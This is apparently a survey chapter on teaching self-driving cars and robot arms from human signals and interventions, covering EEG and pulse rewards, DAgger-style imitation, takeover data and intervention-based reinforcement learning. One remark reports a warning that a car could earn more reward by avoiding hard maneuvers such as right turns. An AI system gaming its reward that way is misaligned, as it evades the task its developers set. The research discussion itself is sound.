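McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, turned fear into a reward. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. The pulse wave in the finger shrinks when a person is frightened, because the body sends blood to the muscles and vital organs. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the view ahead, so later training needed no people. The car then learned by reinforcement learning with the reward

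total = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

where the task reward was, for example, the car's speed. With λ = 1 the car ignored the pulse, and with very low values it hardly moved, because standing still frightens nobody. Values around 0.25 worked best. The car learned faster than with the task reward alone and crashed less while learning. It also did better than a car whose reward used its exact distance from the walls, which suggests that the drivers' pulses reflected more than closeness, such as taking a turn too fast.

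#### Brain responses

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can detect the error-related potential, a characteristic response the brain produces when a person notices a mistake, even a robot's. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that the person had noticed an error, and the arm's reward rose as that probability fell. For most of the 12 people, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time.

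Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG signal. It never succeeded with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a reward that engineers had designed in detail. A noisy signal can therefore help a lot when the alternative is almost no feedback. But the EEG came from an earlier experiment in which the volunteers watched a different robot, and Kim replayed it during training. The result shows that learning can tolerate decoding errors of this size, but not that people watching this arm would have produced useful responses. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found faster learning with a simulated arm, although the benefit depended on how much weight the brain signal received.

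*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to driving. Volunteers in a virtual-reality simulator followed a car that braked without warning, and their EEG showed a strong response 300 to 500 milliseconds later. As in the pulse experiment, a network learned to predict the signal from the scene. It correctly predicted whether the response would be strong 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then penalized a simulated car for entering scenes that would provoke a strong response.

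| Training signal | Emergency braking score | Left turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards only | 16 | 45 |
| Plus people's choices between pairs of clips | 66 | 49 |
| Plus predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The scores, out of 100, combine the distance completed with a penalty for collisions. The gain over ordinary rewards in the braking test is large, but the 13-point lead over clip comparisons is much less certain, since the braking scores of those two methods varied by 31 and 39 points across five training runs. The comparisons were also easier to collect. Three people made them in about ten hours, while the EEG study recruited 32 people and dropped 12 because they felt sick in the headset or didn't engage with the driving.

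#### Why the signals remain noisy

Decoders work much better on people whose data they were trained on. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 15 passengers in a simulated car. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous moments and the share of safe moments that the decoder classifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

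| Task | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting a hazard before it begins, same person | 95.3% |
| Recognizing danger as it begins, same person | 85.0% |
| Recognizing danger, same person in another session | 77.0% |
| Recognizing danger, a new person | 64.9% |

Even at 85% accuracy, the decoder raises far more false alarms than correct ones when danger is rare. If one moment in 100 is dangerous and the decoder is equally accurate on dangerous and safe moments, then in 1,000 moments it catches eight or nine of the ten dangerous ones and raises about 149 false alarms. With a new person, it catches six or seven and raises about 347. Yang and colleagues decoded the signals but did not train a car with them.

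The body also reacts to many things other than bad driving. In van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues' *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people rode in a simulator that braked for a pedestrian. Of the 24 whose faces the software could analyze, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, and fear was never the main expression. A model that used the car's motion and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, matched people's reported discomfort well. But on real roads, *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation* found that skin conductance stood out from its normal level in fewer than half of risky events, and a neural network could not identify individual events from the body signals.

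For now, these signals seem better suited to choosing which clips a person should review than to setting a car's reward. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) proposes using supervising drivers' brain signals to choose clips. A false alarm then wastes a minute of a reviewer's time instead of training the car to be too cautious on an empty street.

### Privacy, consent and secrecy

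A takeover clip can reveal a driver's home, the faces of people on the pavement and, if the cabin has a microphone, a private conversation. Removing the driver's name gives only limited protection, because a car that starts from the same driveway every morning is easy to trace. Developers also have a good reason to keep drivers distinguishable in the data. Wang and Zhou put different drivers in their training and test data so that a model can't score well just by recognizing someone's habits. A random code for each driver is enough for that, provided that the company stores the key linking codes to names elsewhere and cuts the start and end off each trip.

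The people who label the clips are another risk. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, including embarrassing scenes from inside people's garages. Tesla had assured customers that the recordings were anonymous, but a former employee said the labeling software could show where they were made.

Consent is simpler in a laboratory than at work. The volunteers in both driving EEG studies gave written consent, and those in Yang and colleagues' study could stop at any time without giving a reason. A safety driver who refuses to wear a sensor may fear losing the job. European data protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to such monitoring, because the employer has too much power over them. Managers would also have other uses for the data, since a sensor that detects surprise can also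 detect drowsiness. Drivers who expect discipline have a reason to take the sensor off or to explain their takeovers in whatever way looks best, so a company that wants accurate data should keep it out of personnel files.

The pulse and driving EEG experiments suggest a way to collect less personal data. Once a network can predict people's responses from the scene, the company can delete the pulse and EEG recordings and keep only the network. Robotaxi passengers also wouldn't have to wear electrodes, which few would accept. People on the street don't get to choose whether they are recorded, so a company should at least blur faces and license plates before anyone reviews a clip.

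Trade secrecy protects the companies more than the people in the recordings. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Missy Cummings argues that companies hide their remote operations because the numbers would show how limited the cars are. Secrecy also slows research. Wang and Zhou relied partly on volunteers' recordings and couldn't see which vehicle a manufacturer's system had chosen to follow, so they often couldn't tell why it failed to brake. Companies could release the number of interventions in each category, and how often two reviewers agreed on the category, without publishing any video.

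## Training on the corrections people make

The simplest way to train on corrections is to copy them. But people often step in too late, or when nothing was wrong, and a policy that copies them learns those habits too.

### Why good driving is not enough

Ordinary recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, so a policy trained only on good driving suffers from compounding error. Once the car drifts out of position, the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and each mistake takes the car further from the situations in the training data.

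Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert it copies, measured in situations the expert gets into. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

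The number of bad decisions can grow roughly with the square of the drive's length, because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and more time left for things to go wrong afterward. Take a drive of 100 seconds with five steering decisions a second, so T is 500, and a policy that errs once in 10,000 decisions. It has about a 5% chance of making at least one mistake. If it never recovers, a mistake spoils about 250 decisions on average, so the expected number of bad decisions is about 12.5. The formula's upper limit is 25. On a drive twice as long, the expected number and the limit are both about four times as large, although the policy is no worse at copying.

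This is a worst case, and real policies often recover by themselves. But more data of the same kind may not help them recover. Ross and his co-authors trained a policy to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving they added to its training data. The laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from the policy's mistakes.

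### DAgger: collecting answers where the policy goes wrong

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on everything.
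5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In early rounds the expert can do some of the driving in step 2, since the first policies get into trouble that later ones will never see. After enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy for which

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most bad decisions that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can undo any mistake within a second, or five decisions, u is about 5. For the 500-decision drive, the part of the limit that grows with distance is then 0.25 bad decisions instead of 25, and it only doubles if the drive is twice as long.

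The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because its ε is the error rate in situations the policies themselves get into. Those are harder to copy than ordinary driving, so the rate may well be higher, though even a tenfold increase would give only 2.5. Mistakes that can't be undone are a bigger problem. On a mountain road without a barrier, one steering error can end the drive, which makes u as large as T and the guarantee no better than the one for plain copying. The proof also assumes a training loss with a single lowest point, which holds for the simple linear controllers in these experiments but not for the neural networks in today's cars.

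In the racing game, DAgger added one lap per round, or about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The copying policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before it reached one and so never showed how to get free. The DAgger policy also got stuck in early rounds, but the program then supplied the right action for those positions.

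### Letting the person choose when to take over

A planning program can give the right action for any situation, but people find this hard. In a DAgger session, the person turns a steering wheel, but the car responds only some of the time or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the car respond in order to steer well. Without that response, they tend to overcorrect, and the policy learns from steering that no driver would do in a normal car.

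HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets a person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the person considers the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and hands control back. Only the person's actions during the takeover are added to the training data. Safety drivers already work this way, so a company can collect this data without changing their job.

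The researchers tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. One person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while watching the simulated obstacles, and a safety driver watched the real surroundings. All three methods started from the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In roughly a kilometer of testing, the plain copying policy left the road six times and hit one simulated car. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one simulated car, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers caution that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing, although their larger simulated tests showed the same pattern.

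Kelly and colleagues also warn against using the method where a person can't quickly recognize danger and respond to it. Even when the person reacts quickly, the recorded actions begin only after the car is in trouble. For example, these recordings might show how to brake hard for a cyclist ten meters away, but not how to slow down gently when the cyclist first looks over a shoulder. A policy trained on many such examples may learn to handle emergencies without learning to avoid them.

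### Leaving out the seconds before a takeover

Most of the data a supervised robot records shows its own behavior. Much of that is worth keeping, because the person watching saw no reason to step in. The exception is the last moments before an intervention, when the robot was making the mistake and the person had not yet reacted. If the developer trains on all the data equally, the robot learns to repeat its mistakes.

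Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, solve this by giving recorded actions different weights. Their system, Sirius, trains a robot arm while a person watches it and takes over when necessary. The training loss for each action is multiplied by

w = share the developer wants / share in the recorded data

Human interventions get half of the total influence on training, and the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention get none. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. The shares of recorded data in the example below are invented.

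| Type of action | Share of the recorded data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human intervention | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Robot, just before an intervention | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 76% | 40% | 0.53 |

The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% better in simulation and 27% better on the real robot than earlier methods. The share of time the person had to intervene also fell from round to round. The real-robot result comes from 32 attempts per method and task, after one training run each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

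In simulation, the policy performed best when interventions were weighted to have half the influence on training, and worse when they had more or less. With too little weight, the policy made poor use of the corrections, and with too much, it learned from too narrow a range of examples. Treating the actions before an intervention as ordinary robot behavior also made the policy worse.

Only one operator worked on each task, and the two-second cut depends on that person's reaction time. If a slower operator needed three seconds, the first second of each mistake would stay in the data as normal behavior. A fleet with thousands of drivers would need a cut that suits most of them, or an estimate of each driver's delay.

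Removing the bad seconds stops the robot from learning to repeat its mistake, but leaves no example of what it should have done instead. This is often acceptable for a robot arm, which can back up and try again. But a car at 25 mph travels 22 meters in two seconds, and braking over that distance might have prevented the emergency.

### Moving late corrections earlier

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, try to fill that gap with data from real drivers. They collected 11,162 takeovers by drivers or safety testers who were supervising the system in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording ran from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

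Ten times a second, the driving model in these cars proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and selects one. Retraining it requires a target path for each recorded moment. The simplest target is the path the car actually took, but if the driver took over three seconds after that moment, the first half of the path is the software's mistake and the second half is the driver's late correction.

#### Making alternative paths

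The researchers first make copies of the recorded path in which the correction comes sooner. If p(s) is the car's position s seconds from now, a copy that acts Δ seconds earlier has the positions

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

In effect, they skip the next Δ seconds of the recording and shift the rest back so it starts at the car's current position. They do this for delays of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s and its driver will start braking at 4 m/s² in two seconds. On the recorded path, the car covers 20 meters before braking and 12.5 meters during it, so it stops after 32.5 meters. In the copy shifted by 1.5 seconds, braking starts in half a second and the car stops after 17.5 meters. If a pedestrian is 25 meters ahead, the car would hit them on the recorded path but stop in time on the shifted one.

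Shifting works less well for steering, because the road doesn't move with the path. A driver who turns right a second sooner at 5 m/s begins the turn five meters early and may hit the curb. Some of the researchers' shifted paths left the drivable area on a curved ramp and during a right turn at night. They discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its direction by more than 30 degrees, and replace it with a random variation of the recorded path.

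They therefore add the model's 32 proposed paths as candidates, along with three random variations of each, made by stretching or shrinking the path forward and sideways. With the recorded path and its five shifted copies, this gives 134 candidates for each moment. The model's proposals are useful when the takeover was unnecessary, since the best path may be the one the car was about to follow.

#### Learning to score them

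A second neural network, the scorer, rates the candidates for a given scene. Two kinds of feedback train it. The first, used on all recordings, teaches it to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the car did. This feedback counts a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is suspect.

For those six seconds, the scorer also learns from a penalty:

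penalty = log(1 + e^(r − a))

Here r is the score of the recorded path, and a is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. If the recorded path scores 2 points above that average, the penalty is 2.13, and if it scores 2 points below, the penalty is 0.13. The scorer therefore learns to give any path that led to a takeover a lower score relative to the alternatives. This doesn't require assuming that a particular alternative was better, which nobody could know because the car never drove it.

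Takeovers aren't labeled as necessary or unnecessary, so every path that contains one counts as bad. Even a needless takeover produces a poor recorded path, because a sound maneuver ends in an unwanted correction. Marking that path down can therefore leave the model's original plan ranked highest. But if drivers often take over at the same harmless place, such as the entrance to their own garage, the scorer may learn to give good driving there low scores.

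#### Replacing only some of the targets

The researchers replace the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of the training data, this changed about 34% of the targets in those six seconds.

They then retrain only the parts of the driving model that propose and select paths. The scorer stays in the data center, so the updated model needs no extra computing power in the car.

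### Does the retrained model drive better?

Ren and colleagues tested the models in a simulator on difficult scenes rebuilt from takeovers left out of training. The test is closed-loop because the simulator generates new camera images and laser measurements as the car departs from its recorded path. A model passes a scene if it clears automated checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs.

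| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct copying | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
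| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Simply copying the takeovers passed 26 more scenes than the deployed model, and the full method, which also repairs flawed corrections, passed another 37. Flawed corrections are therefore still worth using, since copying them without repair produced more than 40% of the total gain.

Direct copying did worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to pass an obstacle. The difference when passing obstacles is a single scene, too little to draw a conclusion from. For cut-ins it is five scenes out of 245, which could also be chance, but late corrections would produce the same pattern. A driver often brakes only after the other car has started to move over, and a model that copies the driver learns to wait as well. In one of the researchers' examples, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed model brakes at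 about 2.5 m/s² and hits the pedestrian, while the retrained model starts braking sooner, reaches about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stops.

The researchers also used the scorer more directly, by training the driving model to produce paths the scorer rated highly. The resulting model passed 77.34% of the scenes. They suspect it drifted toward paths unlike those the scorer had learned from, where the scorer's ratings were unreliable.

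#### Which parts matter

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. Because of hardware faults, they had to leave out different scenes in different comparisons, so the full method's score varies slightly from one comparison to another.

| Change | Success rate | Full method on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No random variations of the model's proposals | 73.23% | 81.48% |
| Five variations of each proposal instead of three | 78.62% | 81.48% |
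| Corrections shifted by 0.5 s only | 75.25% | 81.48% |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 s | 75.93% | 81.48% |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded driving | 77.16% | 81.39% |
| Recorded path replaced whenever another scores higher | 79.36% | 81.39% |

Most of the benefit of shifting came from the two longest shifts, of 2 and 2.5 seconds. Those are close to the two-second reaction time of the Sirius operator, although one robot operator is weak evidence about drivers. But without the random variations, the method did slightly worse than direct copying, even with all five shifts.

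Luck may also explain part of the difference in these scores between settings. Going from three variations to five lowered the score by nearly three points for no obvious reason, and each score appears to come from a single trained model. The gain over direct copying is probably too large to be luck alone, but another fleet might need different settings.

Selective replacement gave a smaller benefit. Without the six-second window and the 0.1 margin, the method replaced 78% of the targets sampled before takeovers and lost two points. The scorer is not accurate enough to replace targets without those limits. On ordinary expert driving, the path it chose was on average 1.56 meters from the expert's over six seconds, while the closest available candidate was 0.33 meters away.

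#### What the simulator leaves out

The other road users in these tests only replay their recorded movements. If the retrained model brakes sooner, the car behind may run into it, and the model fails a scene it might have passed on a real road. The error can also favor the model, because an oncoming driver who swerved to avoid the original car will swerve again in the simulation, even if the new model gives them no reason to.

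The checks the researchers list are mostly about collisions. A very timid car could pass many of them, and so could one that misses its turn, even though navigation was the most common reason for takeovers. The researchers didn't test the retrained model on a road in the study. A trial with safety drivers would show whether they take over less often, the result that matters most to a company trying to reduce supervision.

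### When the "human" is a computer program

Two related methods, *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues), reach high scores without human drivers. Their expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator. In TakeAD, PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the policy's.

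#### Preferring the expert's action

TakeAD combines DAgger with preference learning, in which a policy learns from comparisons between a better action and a worse one. Just copying the expert's actions may not change what a car does. Suppose a policy gives "keep going" a probability of 70% and "brake" 10%, and the expert brakes. After some copying, the probabilities might be 45% and 40%, so a car that takes the most probable action still keeps going.

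Preference learning compares the two actions directly. With p for probability, its loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(γ − β log(p(expert's action) / p(policy's action))))

where β and γ are constants, both 0.1 in TakeAD. In the example the loss starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.74 when the two actions become equally probable. TakeAD subtracts 0.74, so the loss is zero once the expert's action is the policy's first choice, and training leaves that example alone.

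The researchers tested this on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. Before the extra training, the policy completed 25.4% of them on time and without a violation. One round of DAgger raised this to 29.8%, one round of preference learning to 33.2%, and both in sequence to 34.9%. After four rounds the figure was 40.8%.

This depends on the expert being right. PDM-Lite never looks away and has no reaction time, so its action is a reasonable example of what the policy should have done. A real driver's recorded path is less reliable. Ren and colleagues' model passed 76.31% of the scenes when they trained its scorer on TakeAD-style pairs, which treat the recorded path as the better one, and 81.39% when they used the penalty, which doesn't rely on that assumption. Results with a simulated expert are therefore a poor guide to how much the same method would gain from real takeovers.

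#### Warnings before the takeover

TakeVLA handles the missing seconds differently from Sirius and from Ren and colleagues, by training its model on written warnings for the second before each takeover. The model writes itself a short instruction before choosing a path, so these warnings can also change how it drives. The researchers measured what each addition contributed in the first round of training. The driving score, out of 100, combines distance completed with a deduction for violations.

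| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| And more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| And warnings before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| And practice by reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

After three rounds, the model completed 73.7% of the routes. The takeovers account for nearly all of the increase in completed routes. The warnings mostly helped the model keep its distance, adding almost half a second to the average time to collision. One would expect this from a model that detects danger sooner, and it could matter more on real roads, where brakes and other drivers are less predictable than in a simulator.

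#### What the policy cannot see

A simulated expert may act on information the policy doesn't receive. TakeAD's gains leveled off after four rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their base model, which can detect a traffic light but not whether it is red or green. Such a policy can learn only that cars sometimes stop near traffic lights, however often the expert brakes at a red one. TakeVLA's model has only a front camera, and its time to collision hardly improved after the first round.

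Human corrections can depend on information the model doesn't have. A safety driver may slow down after hearing a siren or making eye contact with a pedestrian, while the model has no microphone and sees the pedestrian as a few dozen pixels. Copying the correction then teaches the car to slow down for no reason it can detect. Engineers could look for this by checking whether similar takeovers keep happening after retraining. If they do, a better sensor may help more than more examples.

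*CoReVLA* (2025) uses real people in an immersive simulator. Their delays and misjudgments are real, but nobody gets hurt, and researchers can repeat a rare scene as often as they like. However, people may drive more boldly when they know a crash is harmless.

### Adding corrections without losing old skills

A model that trains only on emergencies can get worse at everything else, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The clearest measurement comes from TakeVLA, in which Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover data in each round of training from 10% to 100%, with ordinary driving making up the rest. The model drove best at 20% and worst at 100%.

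The best share may differ for other machines. Sirius gave interventions half the influence, but its robot repeated one task in one place, so it had fewer other skills to lose. When the researchers limited its memory to 500 attempts, throwing out the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked best. For one task, this kept only 15% of the data with no loss of performance, and the policy learned about twice as fast.

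A policy may also memorize the corrections if there are only a few. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for self-driving buses, creates more training examples from each disengagement by changing the positions of nearby road users while keeping the bus's route the same. The policy learns to tell the safe examples from the unsafe ones. In tests on urban bus routes, this improved planning performance by 48.6% compared with retraining on the disengagements alone. DTCCL varies the part of the scene that Ren and colleagues leave fixed, so the two approaches could complement each other.

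Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data arrives. Haohan Yang, Yanxin Zhou and colleagues added human guidance to continual learning for self-driving cars in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*. Ren and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, cite it for the idea that takeover logs give feedback on a model's own driving. Their study covers a single update, so it does not show whether the gains would add up or fade over repeated updates.

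They also tested that update only on difficult scenes. If a car meets such a scene once every 1,000 miles, raising the success rate from 70.87% to 81.60% prevents one failure about every 9,300 miles. If the update also introduced a similarly severe fault that appeared once every 9,300 miles of ordinary driving, that fault would cancel the gain, and a test made up of takeover scenes would not reveal it.

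## Training on the fact that a person stepped in

A person who presses stop shows that something was wrong, but not what the machine should have done. The press is still useful, because people often recognize a mistake more easily than they correct it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Reinforcement learning can use the driver's judgment without copying the late braking, because the developer turns the intervention into a reward or a penalty.

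### Paying for distance

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used a safety driver's interventions to train a Renault Twizy, a small electric car with one camera, on a 250-meter stretch of private road. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the attempt. The total reward was therefore roughly the distance the car covered before the person stepped in, so the researchers did not have to program a definition of good steering.

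The policy started with random settings and trained on the car's own computer while the driver steered back to the middle of the road for the next attempt.

| Policy | Training attempts | Distance driven in training | Interventions in a 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | 11 |
| Trained on raw camera images | 35 | 298.8 m | 1 |
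| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 0 |

The compressed images came from a second neural network, which reduced each picture to a short list of numbers so that the driving policy had less to learn. Fifteen minutes of training is very little, but the task was easy. The car went no faster than 10 km/h, met no traffic during its attempts, and was tested on the road where it had trained. The table also shows only the best result for each policy.

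Kendall and colleagues point out that this reward becomes less informative as the car improves. If a safety driver steps in only once every few months, the car gets one mistake to learn from in that time. They also warn that the car could collect more reward by avoiding difficult maneuvers, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic.

### Spreading the blame over earlier seconds

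By the time a person steps in, the decision that caused the trouble may be several seconds old. Reinforcement learning can trace the blame back to it with a value estimate. Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner expects after taking action a in situation s. After each step, training moves this estimate toward

r + γ × Q(next situation, best next action)

where r is the reward for the step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count less.

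Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, γ is 0.95, and the only reward is −1 for the last step before an intervention. If the intervention is already unavoidable, the estimate becomes −1 for that last step, −0.60 for the step one second earlier, and −0.36 for the step two seconds earlier.

Now suppose that braking one second before the intervention would have prevented it. At that moment, braking has a value near zero and holding speed has a value of −0.60, so the policy learns to brake. Earlier actions are penalized much less, because the car could still have recovered. This is more precise than discarding a fixed two seconds, as Sirius does. But it works only if the training data contain some attempts in which the car braked in time. Otherwise, the network has to estimate the value of braking without examples.

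### A penalty for each intervention

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 for the step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The person may then control the machine for a few steps, and the algorithm also trains on those steps, without assuming that the person's actions were good.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF mostly with simulated experts, who intervened with 95% probability when

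Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, policy's action) + δ

and with 5% probability otherwise. Q_ref is the standard by which the expert judges actions, and δ is how much worse than their own action the expert will tolerate. Separating judging from acting let the researchers create experts who performed a task badly but could still tell when the robot was doing worse. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert, and HG-DAgger is the method that copies human takeovers.

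| Simulated task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With poor experts, copying produced poor policies, while RLIF scored far higher than the experts themselves. The random interventions were a test of whether timing matters, and for the pen and the walker it clearly does. The hopper scored 75 even with random interventions, so part of its success must have come from something other than timing, perhaps the expert's actions or the small set of recordings it started with.

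Testing with these simulated experts favors RLIF, since few people who perform a task at 15% of the standard would judge it almost perfectly. When the researchers made the experts' judgment worse, the policies got worse too. But RLIF also worked when a real person supervised a robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, succeeding every time after six rounds of practice that took 20 minutes in all. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

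The theory explains why judgment can matter more than skill. Let V* be the best possible total reward, V_exp the total the expert would earn, and V_ref the total for someone who acted on the expert's judgment. Then

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε is how often the policy's actions differ from those of the expert or the reference. The corresponding limit for DAgger has only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. If the best total is 100, the expert earns 60 and the expert's judgment is worth 95, the first part of the limit is 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. These are only upper limits, so they don't guarantee that RLIF wins. On the walking task with a nearly perfect expert, one version of HG-DAgger scored 113 against RLIF's 109.

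### Scoring both actions

A takeover provides more information than a stop press, because the computer can record both what the policy wanted to do and what the person did. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write these preferences directly into the value estimates. Whenever a person is in control, training reduces the loss

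(Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, policy's action) + 1)²

This pushes the value of the person's action toward +1 and the value of the policy's action toward −1. The algorithm also applies the update from the previous section to all recorded steps, with r set to zero, which spreads these values to earlier moments. With γ at 0.99, a situation 100 steps before one of the person's actions can get a value of about 0.37. The method needs no other reward.

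The researchers had people supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic, using a keyboard to take over.

| Method | Steps of training | Crashes during training | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| TD3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| Proxy values, without spreading | 40,500 | 70 | 22% |
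| Proxy values, full method | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |

Human supervision greatly reduced the training needed and prevented more than 1,600 crashes, though people had to drive for 37% of the steps. Spreading the values accounts for most of the success. The difference from HG-DAgger is large, but HG-DAgger was run only once, and the researchers report results from each method's best saved version rather than its last.

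Peng and colleagues also found that the policy must be easy for a person to monitor. Reinforcement learning often adds random variation to a policy's actions to discover new ones. In another simulator, this made the car swerve unpredictably, people struggled to respond, and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%. The researchers also found that poor human driving harms what the policy learns, so RLIF seems the better choice when the supervisor judges well when to step in but handles the controls poorly.

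### Rewarding the finished task

If a computer can recognize success, a developer can reward success directly and use interventions only to help the machine reach it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms this way for jobs such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard. For each task, the researchers train a classifier on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The robot earns a reward when the classifier detects a finished task, and it receives no penalty for an intervention.

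HIL-SERL stores its training data in two memories. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other stores the robot's practice. Human corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from the two memories, so a correction has more influence than one of the robot's own actions.

Robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of 12 tasks. Policies trained to copy people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, using corrections for ten of the tasks and demonstrations alone for the other two. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6. A policy that copies people can't easily become faster than they are, whereas HIL-SERL uses a discounted reward, which is worth more the sooner the robot earns it. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Even after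 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would be too high for many factories.

The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot fitted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard. But it reached a 100% success rate at flipping an object in a pan by practicing without corrections.

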